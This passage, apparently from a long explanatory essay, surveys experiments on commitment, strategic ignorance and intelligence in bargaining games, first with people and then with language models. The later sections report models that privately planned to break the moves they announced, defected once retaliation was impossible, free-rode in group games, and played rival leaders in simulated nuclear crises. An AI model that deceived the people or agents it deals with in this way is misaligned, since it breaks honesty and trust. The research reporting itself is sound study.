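Players who visibly refused to look at their partner's demand earned 15 points more than those who looked, and their partners did no worse. When both knew that the player would not see the demand, each asked for exactly 50 almost nine times in ten, so they seldom ended up with nothing. Refusing secretly was a bad mistake, because the partner assumed the player would probably look and asked for about 60 on average, while the player asked for about 49. Part of these differences may reflect who chose to look and when, since players made that choice themselves and refused more often in later rounds.

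People saw at once that useful information was worth having, but took much longer to realize that they should avoid harmful information. They were more likely to refuse information if earlier refusals had earned them more. They also refused more often over time, even after accounting for those earnings, which Poulsen and Roos attribute to a better understanding of the game. A player who could never see the other player's demand would have had the same advantage from the first round, without having to learn to refuse.

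Players may find commitment harder to understand in more complicated games. Poulsen and Roos compare their results with a 2006 experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann, in which two competing manufacturers chose when to set their output. Producing early was always better, yet many players waited, and the share who waited fell very slowly. Players in that experiment had to learn how output affected profits as well as the value of moving first.

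### Not knowing what an offer costs the other player

A player can also gain by not knowing the other's payoffs. *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2011) reports an experiment in which a proposer offers one of two options, and both players get nothing if the responder rejects it. Option A pays the proposer €6 and option B pays her €4. The responder's payoffs are set by chance, with two equally likely cases. In one, he gets €5 from A and €1 from B, so both players prefer A. In the other, he gets €1 from A and €5 from B, so their interests conflict. He always knows which case applies.

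Conrads and Irlenbusch recruited 592 people, mostly students, at a laboratory in Cologne. Each person played once with an anonymous partner. Some proposers knew the responder's payoffs, some had no way to find out, and some could find out for free by pressing a button. In one version, the button worked only half the time, and the responder could not tell whether an ignorant proposer had pressed it. Responders said in advance whether they would accept each option. The table covers the cases in which the players' interests conflicted.

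| The proposer | Proposers who offered A | Responders willing to accept A |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the payoffs automatically | 9 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Had no way to find out | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Could find out, and did | 3 of 35 | 14 of 35 |
| Could find out, and chose not to | 12 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Pressed the unreliable button and found out | 3 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Did not find out, for reasons hidden from the responder | 28 of 31 | 21 of 31 |
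| Could find out, but the responder never learned whether she had | 5 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

Ignorance of the payoffs helped proposers who had no choice about it. Across both kinds of case, they averaged €5.69, compared with €5.19 for proposers who automatically knew the payoffs. Responders were willing to accept an offer of just €1 from someone who could not have known the payoffs, but many rejected the same offer from someone who had found them out.

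Choosing to be ignorant was less clearly profitable. About a quarter of proposers chose it when the responder would learn whether they knew. Responders were somewhat more forgiving of a greedy offer from a proposer who had chosen not to know than from one who knew, which Conrads and Irlenbusch had not expected. However, earnings did not differ significantly. The acceptance rates in the table suggest that an ignorant proposer who offers A would average €3.50 when interests conflict and €6 when they don't, or €4.75 overall. A proposer who finds out and always offers the option the responder prefers would average €5.

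With the unreliable button, the ignorant proposers averaged €5.20, significantly more than the informed ones' €4.83. The ignorant proposers had an excuse, because the responder could not rule out that they had tried to find out. But the groups were small. When interests conflicted, only 12 responders faced a proposer who had visibly chosen ignorance.

The proposers who avoided the information also seem to have been greedier to begin with. When asked what they would have done had they learned that interests conflicted, 12 of 23 said they would still have offered A. Only 3 of the 35 proposers who did learn this offered A. One proposer wrote that he had avoided the information to have an excuse. Most who stayed ignorant expected responders to accept A, while most who found out thought responders would reject it from an ignorant proposer.

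Earlier experiments had mixed results on whether ignorance helps a bargainer. Conrads and Irlenbusch cite a 1960 study by Siegel and Fouraker in which buyers knew both sides' payoffs and sellers knew only their own. The sellers tended to do better, apparently because they lacked realistic expectations and so demanded more and conceded less, but the difference was not significant. By contrast, in a 1982 study by Roth and Murnighan, bargainers who knew how much money there was to divide made lower offers to people who did not know and so could not tell how small their share was.

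Conrads and Irlenbusch also describe a 2007 experiment by Poulsen and Tan that resembles Brams's paradox of omniscience. Each responder set the smallest offer he would accept, and the proposer could look up this minimum for free before making her offer. Proposers who looked it up offered exactly the minimum. But responders set higher minimums when proposers could look, so the opportunity to look worked against the proposers. A third of the proposers didn't look and offered half the money.

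### Refusing to yield

In the Copenhagen experiment, a man who knows that the woman will see his demand should in theory ask for at least 99 of the 100 points. When she always saw it, men asked for about 60 on average. Larger demands were seldom a good idea, because many women responded by asking for more than was left, which gave both players nothing. In the table below, the second column shows how often women did this, the third shows how many points the man got on average from each demand, and the last shows how often women would have had to do it to bring his average to exactly 50.

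| He demands | She refuses | He averages | Refusals needed to bring him down to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 22% | 51 | 23% |
| 70 | 32% | 48 | 29% |
| 75 | 35% | 49 | 33% |
| 80 | 70% | 24 | 38% |

The last column shows Yudkowsky's policy of refusing an unfair demand just often enough to make it unprofitable. The students refused demands from 65 to 75 about as often as the policy requires, and refused a demand for 80 far more often. They probably didn't calculate how often to refuse. A group of people with different tempers could produce the same pattern if some give in to a demand for 70 and others don't.

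In the Cologne experiment, a proposer who knows that interests conflict can offer option A, which earns them €6 if the responder accepts, or option B, which earns them an almost certain €4. A therefore earns the proposer less than B on average if more than a third of responders reject it. When proposers automatically knew the payoffs, 31 percent of responders would have rejected A, compared with 60 percent when proposers had chosen to find out.

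These players had little to gain from refusing. Partners were anonymous, the Cologne game lasted one round, and players in Copenhagen changed partners at random, so refusing did almost nothing for a player's reputation. They may have refused out of anger, or because they were applying a rule that works well with people they meet again. Either way, a player who is expected to refuse has some of the advantage that Frank attributed to a visible temper, even though players in these experiments could not see each other's faces.

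Refusing also cost little. A responder in Cologne gave up €1 to take €6 away from the proposer, and a woman in Copenhagen who refused a demand for 80 gave up 20 points, or about 70 cents. In Chicken, a driver who refuses to swerve loses as much as the person she is punishing. Experimenters can vary the losses from a crash, as Rapoport and Chammah did with repeated Chicken, but only up to what volunteers will accept. So the experiments don't show how many people would refuse if it could ruin them. Even a 10 percent refusal rate would matter a great deal then, because the more a driver loses in a crash, the worse a bet it is to commit to going straight.

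Most of the participants were also students at a single university, dividing money that neither player had earned. They readily saw an even split as fair, and they generally knew when they were being treated unfairly. People in disputes over land or wages may not share a standard of fairness, and then refusing demands they consider unfair can itself cause a fight, as in the 100-acre example.

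## Experiments comparing more and less intelligent players

Some researchers have measured people's intelligence and then watched them play. People with high scores generally reason further and predict others better, and in repeated games they cooperate more with each other. But when both players know who scored higher, the lower scorer sometimes does better as a result.

Most of these studies use Raven's test, in which a person sees a grid of patterns with one missing and picks the missing one from several options. The test requires no reading or special knowledge. Of the abilities described at the start, it seems to come closest to measuring how well someone works out best responses. It doesn't directly measure skill at influencing other people.

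### Guessing games

In the guessing game, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the prize is fixed, one player's win is the others' loss. The average can't exceed 100, so it makes no sense to name a number above 67. If everyone realizes this, it makes no sense to name a number above 44 either, and so on down to 0, the only equilibrium. *Fluid Intelligence and Cognitive Reflection in a Strategic Environment* (Hanaki, Jacquemet and colleagues, 2016) reports that in many experiments about a third of players name a number above 67 and at least another third name one between 44 and 67.

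In a 2016 study, the economists David Gill and Victoria Prowse had people play this game repeatedly. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) write in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that the more intelligent players reasoned better and reached the equilibrium faster. Hanaki and colleagues add that these players adapted their play to their opponents' ability.

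Adapting matters because the equilibrium is rarely the winning number at first. If the average is 45, the player closest to 30 wins, so a player who works out the equilibrium and chooses 0 does worse than one who chooses 50. In another experiment that Hanaki and colleagues cite, with 20 players in each game, people with higher ability predicted the others' choices more accurately.

Hanaki and colleagues ran an experiment in Paris with 200 people, using games in which the players' interests largely coincide. In one game, the first player could take €8.50, leaving the second player with €3, or let her decide. She could then choose either €10 for him and €5 for herself, or €6.50 for him and €4.75 for herself. Both earn the most if he lets her decide and she chooses the larger amounts, but pairs reached this outcome only 58 percent of the time over ten rounds.

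People with higher Raven scores were more likely to choose the larger amounts as the second player and to make the best response as the first. Some first players faced a computer and knew that it always chose the larger amounts. High scorers played differently against the computer than against a person, whose choice was uncertain, while low scorers did not. Still, test scores explained only a small part of the failures.

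### Groups sorted by test score

Proto and colleagues studied how intelligence affects people who can gain by cooperating. Their experiments, published in 2019, involved 792 people at the University of Warwick, almost none of whom had studied game theory. The figures here come from the 2017 version of their working paper.

Participants took Raven's test and came back two days later to play. In some sessions everyone had a high score, and in others everyone had a low one. The experimenters didn't tell players how they had formed the groups, and of about 100 they asked afterwards, only one or two guessed that the grouping had to do with intelligence.

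Players played with anonymous partners from their own session. After each round there was a 75 percent chance of another round with the same partner, so a match lasted four rounds on average. When a match ended, everyone got a new partner, and play continued this way for 45 minutes.

In one of the games, a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player got 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 50 and the other got 12. Defecting against a cooperator therefore gains 2 points in that round. But if the partner then defects for the rest of the match, the first defector gets 23 fewer points a round than under mutual cooperation, or 69 fewer over an average of three more rounds.

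The high-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated at about the same rate in the first few matches. Cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90 percent in the high-scoring groups but stayed at about 40 percent in the low-scoring ones.

The gap grew out of a small difference in behavior. After both players cooperated in a round, low scorers were slightly more likely to defect in the next, and their partners usually retaliated. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which a person can state a rule but fails to follow it. They also estimated which strategies people used in their last five matches and what each strategy would earn per round.

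| | High-scoring groups | Low-scoring groups |
|---|---|---|
| Players who always defected | 4% | 44% |
| Average from always defecting | 32.7 | 29.0 |
| Average from cooperating until the partner defects | 46.9 | 36.4 |

Always defecting was a mistake in both kinds of group. A low scorer who did it could have gained about 7 points a round by switching. But even with the best strategy, a player would have earned about 10 points a round less in a low-scoring group than in a high-scoring one. Much of the benefit of intelligence in this game therefore came from having intelligent partners.

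High scorers also decided faster, so they had played more rounds by the end. When Proto and colleagues compared the groups after equal numbers of rounds, 21 percent of high scorers and 43 percent of low scorers were always defecting. More practice therefore explains some of the difference in the table, but not most of it.

When the experimenters made cooperation less valuable by lowering the chance of another round to 50 percent, high-scoring and low-scoring groups both cooperated little, except in one high-scoring session. High scorers were therefore not simply nicer than low scorers.

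### A game like Chicken, and two games without temptation

Another of their games is a modified Hawk-Dove game, and its payoffs have the same order as those in Chicken.

| | Second player gives way | Second player insists |
|---|---|---|
| First player gives way | 48, 48 | 12, 52 |
| First player insists | 52, 12 | 10, 10 |

Pairs in the high-scoring groups tended to give way together more often as the session went on. Pairs in the low-scoring groups did so less often, and more of their rounds ended with one player insisting and the other giving way, which earns players an average of 32 points instead of 48.

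The remaining games offer no quick gain to a player who breaks a good arrangement. In the Stag Hunt, a player who hunts hare always gets 25 points, while a player who hunts stag gets 48 if the other does too and nothing otherwise. The Battle of the Sexes pays 48 points to one player and 25 to the other if they match, and nothing if they don't, so the fair solution is to take turns getting the larger payoff.

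| Game | Good arrangement | Immediate effect of breaking it | How often players broke it | Did low scorers break it more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both cooperate | Gain of 2 | 2.5% | Yes |
| Game like Chicken | Both give way | Gain of 4 | 7.4% | Yes |
| Stag Hunt | Both hunt stag | Loss of 23 | 0.8% | No clear difference |
| Battle of the Sexes | Take turns | Loss of 25 or 48 | 1.9% | No clear difference |

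Intelligence thus mattered most where players had to pass up a small gain now to keep a larger one later. In the Battle of the Sexes, high and low scorers coordinated equally often and earned about the same on average, but high scorers were over 10 percentage points more likely to take turns. Low scorers more often repeated the same outcome, so one partner kept getting the larger share.

It's hard to say how far the result for the game like Chicken applies to more dangerous versions. In this game, a player who refuses to give way to someone insistent loses only 2 points, so bullying is easy to resist, and a successful bully gets only 4 points more than by compromising. With the payoffs used earlier for Chicken, the player who refuses loses 9 points and the bully gains 1. These players also met only people with similar scores, so the experiment shows that intelligent people compromise well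 with each other, but not who gives way when an intelligent player meets a less intelligent one.

Test scores also correlate with other traits that could affect how people play. Proto and colleagues took account of personality and attitudes to risk, and ran further sessions of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which they grouped people by personality. Agreeable groups initially cooperated about 10 percentage points more than disagreeable ones, but most of that difference disappeared over time. Conscientious groups cooperated less, apparently because cautious people didn't want to risk being the only one to cooperate. Intelligence had a larger and more lasting effect than either trait. More and less intelligent players may still differ in ways the researchers didn't measure, since researchers can't assign intelligence at random.

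### Mixing high and low scorers

Some of the Warwick sessions mixed high and low scorers. A person of any given intelligence earned about 3 points a round less in a low-scoring group than in a mixed one. High-scoring groups did not do statistically significantly better than mixed ones. In the mixed sessions, high scorers cooperated more and earned more than low scorers, but their earnings converged toward the end. Proto and colleagues took this as evidence that the more intelligent players weren't exploiting the others.

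In *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) looked more closely at mixing high and low scorers, with 214 people in Heidelberg playing the same Prisoner's Dilemma. About half played in groups sorted by score and the rest in mixed groups. Overall, mixed groups cooperated more and earned higher average payoffs. Low scorers did better in mixed groups than in groups of their own, while high scorers did worse.

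After a partner defected, high scorers in mixed groups were less likely to return to cooperation than high scorers who played only with each other. The researchers explain this with a model in which less intelligent players more often make mistakes in carrying out their strategies, such as losing track of what they meant to do next. As these mistakes become more common, more players shift to harsher strategies, including always defecting.

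A harsh response can teach a partner that defecting leaves them worse off, and low scorers in mixed groups did learn to cooperate. High scorers lost some of their own payoff in teaching them. An intelligent player is therefore a valuable partner in this game, and the less intelligent player may gain more from the pairing.

### A single play of the Prisoner's Dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, defecting always gives a higher payoff, and players have no later rounds to protect. In *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Kanazawa and Fontaine (2013) had 68 people, mostly students at the London School of Economics, play once with a partner they never met. Afterwards they took an intelligence test similar to Raven's. Of those who scored at or below the median, 53 percent had cooperated, compared with 37 percent of those who scored above it.

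Kanazawa and Fontaine suggest that human brains evolved to deal with people one would probably meet again, and that intelligence helps people recognize that an anonymous, one-time game is different. Half the participants made their choice in front of a video of a man who seemed to be playing the same game. The video raised cooperation from 35 to 56 percent, although the man couldn't see them. The effect looked much stronger among participants with low intelligence scores, but the sample was too small to establish that difference.

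The sample is also small for the main result, since a gap of 16 percentage points between groups of 38 and 30 people could easily arise by chance. The relationship was statistically significant when Kanazawa and Fontaine used exact scores and controlled for sex and the video, but a larger study needs to confirm it.

If the observed rates of cooperation are right, the same choices help an intelligent individual but hurt a group of intelligent people. The payoffs were the same as in the Prisoner's Dilemma described at the start. Each half would average the following payoffs at those rates.

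| | Against any participant | Against someone from the same half |
|---|---|---|
| Higher scorers | 2.29 | 1.97 |
| Lower scorers | 2.06 | 2.30 |

Higher scorers do better than lower scorers when the two groups play together, because they defect more. When higher scorers play only with each other, they do worse because they meet more defectors. In the repeated game, by contrast, high scorers benefited from playing with each other.

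Other evidence from short games is mixed. Kanazawa and Fontaine cite a 2009 study by Burks and colleagues in which one player in a Prisoner's Dilemma chose before the other. More intelligent people cooperated more when they chose first, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for attitudes to risk. Intelligent people tend to be less averse to risk, and cooperating first is risky because the other player may not reciprocate. Proto and colleagues note that in the same study, the more intelligent players who chose second gave more to partners who had been generous and less to those who hadn't. They seem to have been more responsive to the other player's choice, rather than more selfish or kinder overall.

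### Sharing a resource

Baggio, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *The importance of cognitive diversity for sustaining the commons*, tested general intelligence separately from social intelligence, by which they meant the ability to work out other people's intentions. The two are only weakly correlated.

Groups of four collected tokens from a shared supply, which grew back at a rate that depended on how much was left. As in Chicken, each person wants the others to hold back, but everyone loses if nobody does. Each group played six rounds. After the third, the tokens began to grow back more slowly for some groups and faster for others.

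When the supply's growth slowed, groups high in both general and social intelligence made it last longest and collected more. Groups high in only one tended to exhaust it sooner. When growth sped up, general intelligence was enough for a group to take advantage.

Baggio and colleagues argue that scarcity forces a group to renegotiate how much each person takes. People with high general intelligence understand the supply better, but they are also better at calculating what they can take for themselves. If they are unsure what the others will do, taking more now may seem safest. When tokens are plentiful, group members have less to argue about, so they can manage without understanding one another well.

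The researchers controlled for how much groups communicated, how much their members trusted people, and several other characteristics. They did not create the differences in intelligence, so the same caution applies as in the Warwick experiments. Their results are for whole groups, and a member who took more than a fair share may have done well while the group did badly.

### When players know who is more intelligent

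A driver in Chicken gains from his opponent's intelligence only if he knows about it. In most of the experiments above, players knew nothing about their partners' test scores. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2023), Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told some players their own score and their partner's approximate score. The 430 participants, in Heidelberg and Frankfurt, each played 26 matches, with a new partner every time.

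In the Prisoner's Dilemma, revealing the scores reduced cooperation in the opening round of a match by about 12 percentage points. The higher-scoring player in each pair became less cooperative, and the drop was larger when the scores were further apart. In those opening rounds, lower-scoring players earned about 2.3 points less than they would have without the information, while their partners earned about the same.

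Lambrecht and colleagues also used two versions of the Battle of the Sexes. In both, a player gets 48 points if the pair settles on the outcome she prefers, and neither player gets anything if they fail to match. If they settle on the other player's preferred outcome, she gets 25 points in one version and 12 in the other.

| Effect of revealing scores | Giving way pays 25 | Giving way pays 12 |
|---|---|---|
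| Higher scorer insists | 6 points more often | No clear change |
| Pair settles on the lower scorer's preferred outcome | 6 points less often | 5 points more often |
| Pair matches at all | 5 points less often | No clear change |

When giving way paid 25, higher scorers tried to impose the outcome they preferred. They didn't get it more often, because some of their partners also insisted and both got nothing. When giving way paid only 12, lower scorers insisted more and earned more than they did without the information.

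Lambrecht and colleagues suggest that people with lower scores are less willing to concede when conceding pays so little, and that their partners anticipate this and don't try to make them concede. They also cite a 2022 study by Alaoui and colleagues in which people played the Battle of the Sexes once and knew which of two ability groups their opponent belonged to. As the payoffs became more unequal, players increasingly settled on the outcome that favored the less able player.

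This is the closest these experiments come to a less intelligent player winning because of a reputation for being less intelligent. If the suggested explanation is right, higher scorers acted much like the driver who swerves because she foresees that the other driver won't. But the study didn't test the explanation directly. The effects were modest, and in the second half of the sessions players' strategies depended less on whether they knew the scores.

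Believing that an opponent is clever can also make people less cooperative. Lambrecht and colleagues describe an experiment by Palacios-Huerta and Volij in which students played the centipede game. Game theory predicts that the first player will take the money immediately instead of letting the pot grow. The students played closer to this prediction against professional chess players than against each other.

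Players in these experiments had no way to commit to a choice. A player who wanted to win the Battle of the Sexes could only keep choosing their preferred option and hope the other player believed they would continue. A low score on the intelligence test may have made that easier to believe. If players had been able to commit, higher scorers could have been just as convincing, and the lower scorers' advantage might have disappeared.

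## Experiments with language models

Researchers can't assign intelligence to people at random, but they can give the same game to many language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compare stronger models with weaker ones. A model can play thousands of rounds at little cost and write out its reasons before every move. These reasons help researchers interpret a choice, though they may not be what produced it.

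The results go out of date quickly. By October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released models newer than any of their models named below.

### Cooperation among 25 models

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, in 51,906 trials. Most trials lasted ten rounds. The models were told the number of rounds and, before each one, were shown all of both players' earlier moves. Moves had neutral labels such as J and F, so a model could not pick one because of its name.

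The models scored similarly on coordination, between 62 and 85 percent. They differed moderately in strategic depth, which Affonso measured with guessing games and similar tests. But in ten games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 percent.

| Developer | Models that played only against fixed programs | Models that also played each other |
|---|---|---|
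| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 (71.5%), Sonnet 4.6 (70.9%), Opus 4.5 (70.4%), Sonnet 4.5 (69.0%) | Claude Haiku 4.5 (39.8%), Haiku 4.5 with reasoning (39.3%) |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 (53.7%), GPT-5.4 (48.4%), GPT-5.3 (23.0%) | GPT-4o Mini (50.3%), GPT-4.1 Mini (38.5%), GPT-4.1 Nano (15.1%), GPT-5 Mini (6.3%), GPT-5 Nano (1.5%) |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro (56.2%), Gemini 3.1 Pro (35.7%) | Gemini 3 Flash (56.8%), 2.5 Flash (28.5%), 2.5 Flash with reasoning (26.5%), 2.0 Flash (8.3%) |
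| DeepSeek | | R1 (36.6%), V3 (31.0%) |
| Others | | Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash (49.4%), Mistral's Ministral 14B (37.5%), Meta's Llama 3.3 70B (19.9%) |

Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability does. The pattern is clearest for Anthropic's four larger models, whose cooperation rates are within 3 percentage points of one another. Rates for both OpenAI's and Google's models range from under 10 percent to over 50, so the developer does not predict any one of those models' cooperation well. Affonso based the conclusion on averages and ranges because the study had too few models per developer for a useful formal test.

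The models' opponents differed too. Nine of the more capable models played only against fixed programs such as Tit for Tat, once for each combination of game and program. The other 16 also played each other. Most models reciprocate, so their opponents affect how often they cooperate. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 69 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated, but only 5 percent after its opponent had defected. Its opponents had cooperated half the time, compared with 72 percent for Claude Opus 4.6's opponents. If Haiku's opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's, and Haiku had responded in the same way, it would have cooperated about 51 percent of the time after the first round instead of 37, closing nearly half the gap between the two models. But Opus's opponents may have cooperated more partly because Opus did.

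Opponents can't explain everything, since the nine models that faced the same programs still ranged from 23 to 71.5 percent.

More cooperation doesn't necessarily mean higher payoffs. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in any round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 percent of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the tenth round. The table shows what simplified versions of these strategies would earn in ten rounds of the standard Prisoner's Dilemma.

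| Strategy | Against Tit for Tat | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Never cooperate | 14 | 10 |
| Play Tit for Tat | 30 | 9 |
| Play Tit for Tat, but defect in the last round | 32 | 9 |

A player who realizes that the last round is different can gain 2 points against Tit for Tat by defecting in it, while a player who never cooperates loses 16. But if both players defect in the last round, each gets 28, which is less than if both had kept cooperating.

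The 38 games included Chicken and a version with a worse crash. Affonso reports one combined measure of how often each model took the risky option, and it was below 0.09 for 20 of the 25 models. Most models therefore seem to have swerved more than nine times in ten, which would make them easy for a program like Bully to exploit. But the measure doesn't show whether models swerved more when the crash was worse, or whether they swerved against every opponent or only against stubborn ones.

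### Whether more reasoning pays

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Affonso compared three such models with similar models that don't. The reasoning model scored higher on strategic depth in all three pairs, but reasoning hardly changed how often Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, cooperated about 6 percentage points more than V3, its non-reasoning counterpart.

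Reasoning may do more harm in public goods games, where each player decides how much to contribute to a group. Suppose four players have 10 tokens each, and every token contributed gives each player half a token. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 20 tokens. If one player contributes nothing while the others contribute everything, that player ends up with 25. If nobody contributes, each ends up with 10. According to *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), reasoning models become free-riders in such games, and *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) also associates calculation with greed. A free-riding model can do better than the others in its group but do badly in a group of its own copies.

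In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, more advanced models did better than basic ones. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) describes seven evolutionary tournaments in which language models competed with programs such as Tit for Tat. Each tournament had five phases, and after each phase successful strategies gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them. The basic models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the advanced ones were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

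The experimenters varied the chance that each round would be the last. When that chance is 25 percent, always cooperating against Tit for Tat earns an average of 12 points per match, and always defecting earns 8. At 75 percent, cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns 5.33. Gemini adapted to these changes better than OpenAI's models, which tended to keep cooperating. In one tournament, Gemini displaced OpenAI's model and all but one of its other rivals. But in the last tournament, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated even more than GPT-4o mini and still outperformed it, so cooperating a lot wasn't always a handicap.

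These patterns didn't persist in the companies' later models. Affonso also found that GPT-4o Mini was more cooperative than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but GPT-5 Nano was far less cooperative than Gemini 3 Flash.

Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, tested GPT-OSS, Llama 3.1 and two versions of Qwen2.5 on every 2 × 2 game in which both players rank the outcomes without ties. They counted 144 such games, compared with Brams's 78, because they counted a game twice if swapping the players' roles changes it. GPT-OSS, a reasoning model from OpenAI, stayed closest to the moves that game theory recommends as the games became harder.

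Eighteen of the games have two equilibria, as Chicken does. Pairs of players using GPT-OSS, the reasoning model, reached an equilibrium in these games 44 to 56 percent of the time. That is about as often as people did, and about as often as two players choosing at random would (50 percent). The other models reached one only 17 to 33 percent of the time. Missing both equilibria isn't always bad, since in Chicken it can mean that both drivers swerve.

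Ferraz and colleagues also examined the numbers inside the models as they played. From these numbers, the researchers could tell which move a model's own payoffs favored, but did no better than chance at telling which move the opponent's payoffs favored. The models may hold that information in a form that this simple test can't detect. If the models lack it, they will struggle to predict opponents, even if they understand their own payoffs well.

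Reasoning models can also miss obvious patterns. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, had GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 play rock-paper-scissors against simple programs. One program repeated its move after losing. After winning, it switched to the move it had just beaten, such as scissors after rock. Anyone who notices this can usually beat it, and people won about 6 more rounds than they lost. R1 lost about 20 more than it won, while V3, which doesn't reason first, lost about 6 more. Against a program with a different rule, R1 finished 7 rounds ahead and V3 about 4 behind.

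Rock-paper-scissors is a game of pure conflict, so R1 could have broken even on average by randomizing correctly. Its reasoning seems to have led it to a wrong theory of its opponent, a program that didn't need any intelligence to benefit from the mistake.

### Familiar games, wording and training

A model may play Chicken well only because its training text discussed Chicken. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, gave perfect answers for textbook games. When given zero-sum games with random payoffs and no names, it came close to an equilibrium in 34 percent of the 2 × 2 games, 18 percent of the 3 × 3 games and 2 percent of the 5 × 5 games. Picking the single move with the best worst case would have succeeded in 72 percent of the 2 × 2 games. After training on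 solved examples, the model succeeded in all of them, so it could learn the method but had not learned it from text about famous games.

The wording of a prompt can also affect what an experiment measures. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) includes prompts that tell a model the other party has committed to an action. One describes a legally binding covenant with enforceable damages. Another describes a contractual promise and presents keeping it as a matter of integrity. A model that cooperates after reading the second prompt may be responding to the commitment or to the moral language.

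Developers also train their models differently, so a more capable model may play differently for reasons unrelated to ability. Affonso attributes most of the variation in cooperation to such training. Ferraz and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen2.5 that had the same initial training, only one of which was then trained to follow instructions. The two made almost the same choices, so further training doesn't always change how a model plays.

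### Negotiation

Stronger models often get better deals from weaker ones. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that larger and more capable models got better prices when models bargained with each other, and that the choice of seller mattered more than the choice of buyer. But it treated price bargaining as zero-sum, a setting where one would expect ability to help. In *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), GPT-4o did much better than the older GPT-3.5 as a seller but worse as a buyer.

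Bargaining hard can mean losing the deal. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) measured how often each model reached a deal and what share of the gains from trade it got when it did. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 first asked for about three times its cost, while other models asked for about twice theirs. It then conceded enough to reach deals often while still getting a large share of the gains. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded little as a seller and got 73 percent of the gains, but it reached a deal only 92 percent of the time, the lowest rate of any seller. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded the most as a buyer and got just 24 percent of the gains.

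Even if failed deals count as zero, Gemini 2.5 Pro got roughly 67 percent of the gains as a seller, so it benefited from being firm. The same failure rate would be much more serious in Chicken. A driver who won 92 percent of the time and crashed the other 8 percent would average a payoff of only about 0.1, barely more than if both drivers always swerved.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) gave some models information about the other side's preferences in negotiations over several issues. The models understood the information, but it didn't reliably get them better deals. They often offered what the other side valued without asking for enough in return, and the opening offers largely determined the final agreements. Their failure to use what they knew is a different problem from the one in Chicken, where foresight can hurt a driver because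 the opponent exploits it.

A model that already has what the other wants may need little skill, because it can just say no. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) reports 1,049 games in which one model asked for something that another held. The outcome depended mainly on the model that received the request, and changing how the other model framed its request had at most a small effect.

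### Announcements and attacks

In most of these experiments, models could say what they would do but could not bind themselves to do it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had three leading models play six repeated games. In each round, a model planned privately, announced a move to the others and then chose one. When models broke their announcements in the games with the most deception, they had planned to do so over 90 percent of the time. The same model could be completely honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another.

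Some models treated nonbinding announcements as binding, and others treated them as empty talk. When different models played together, this difference led to payoff gaps that appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. In Chicken, a player who trusts a nonbinding announcement swerves for an opponent who is still free to swerve.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), models could attack or do nothing in each round, and the first attack ended the game. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, and versions of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Each version of the game had 80 runs.

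| Version of the game | Runs that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players who don't know how long the game will last | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who know it will last ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who can exchange nonbinding messages | 42.5% |

The payoffs have the same order as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, not Chicken. The worst outcome is to be attacked while doing nothing, so a player who expects an attack does best to attack too. An attack ends the game, so nobody can retaliate later. Some increase in attacks with three players is therefore unsurprising, since any one of them can end the game.

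When the players knew which round was last, they reasoned backward much like the rivals in Selten's chain-store paradox. Every run ended in an attack, after an average of 1.7 peaceful rounds. Messages reduced attacks even though players could break their promises.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, each model predicted the other's action, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both models chose at the same time, from options ranging from surrender to full nuclear war.

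| Record against the other models | No deadline | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
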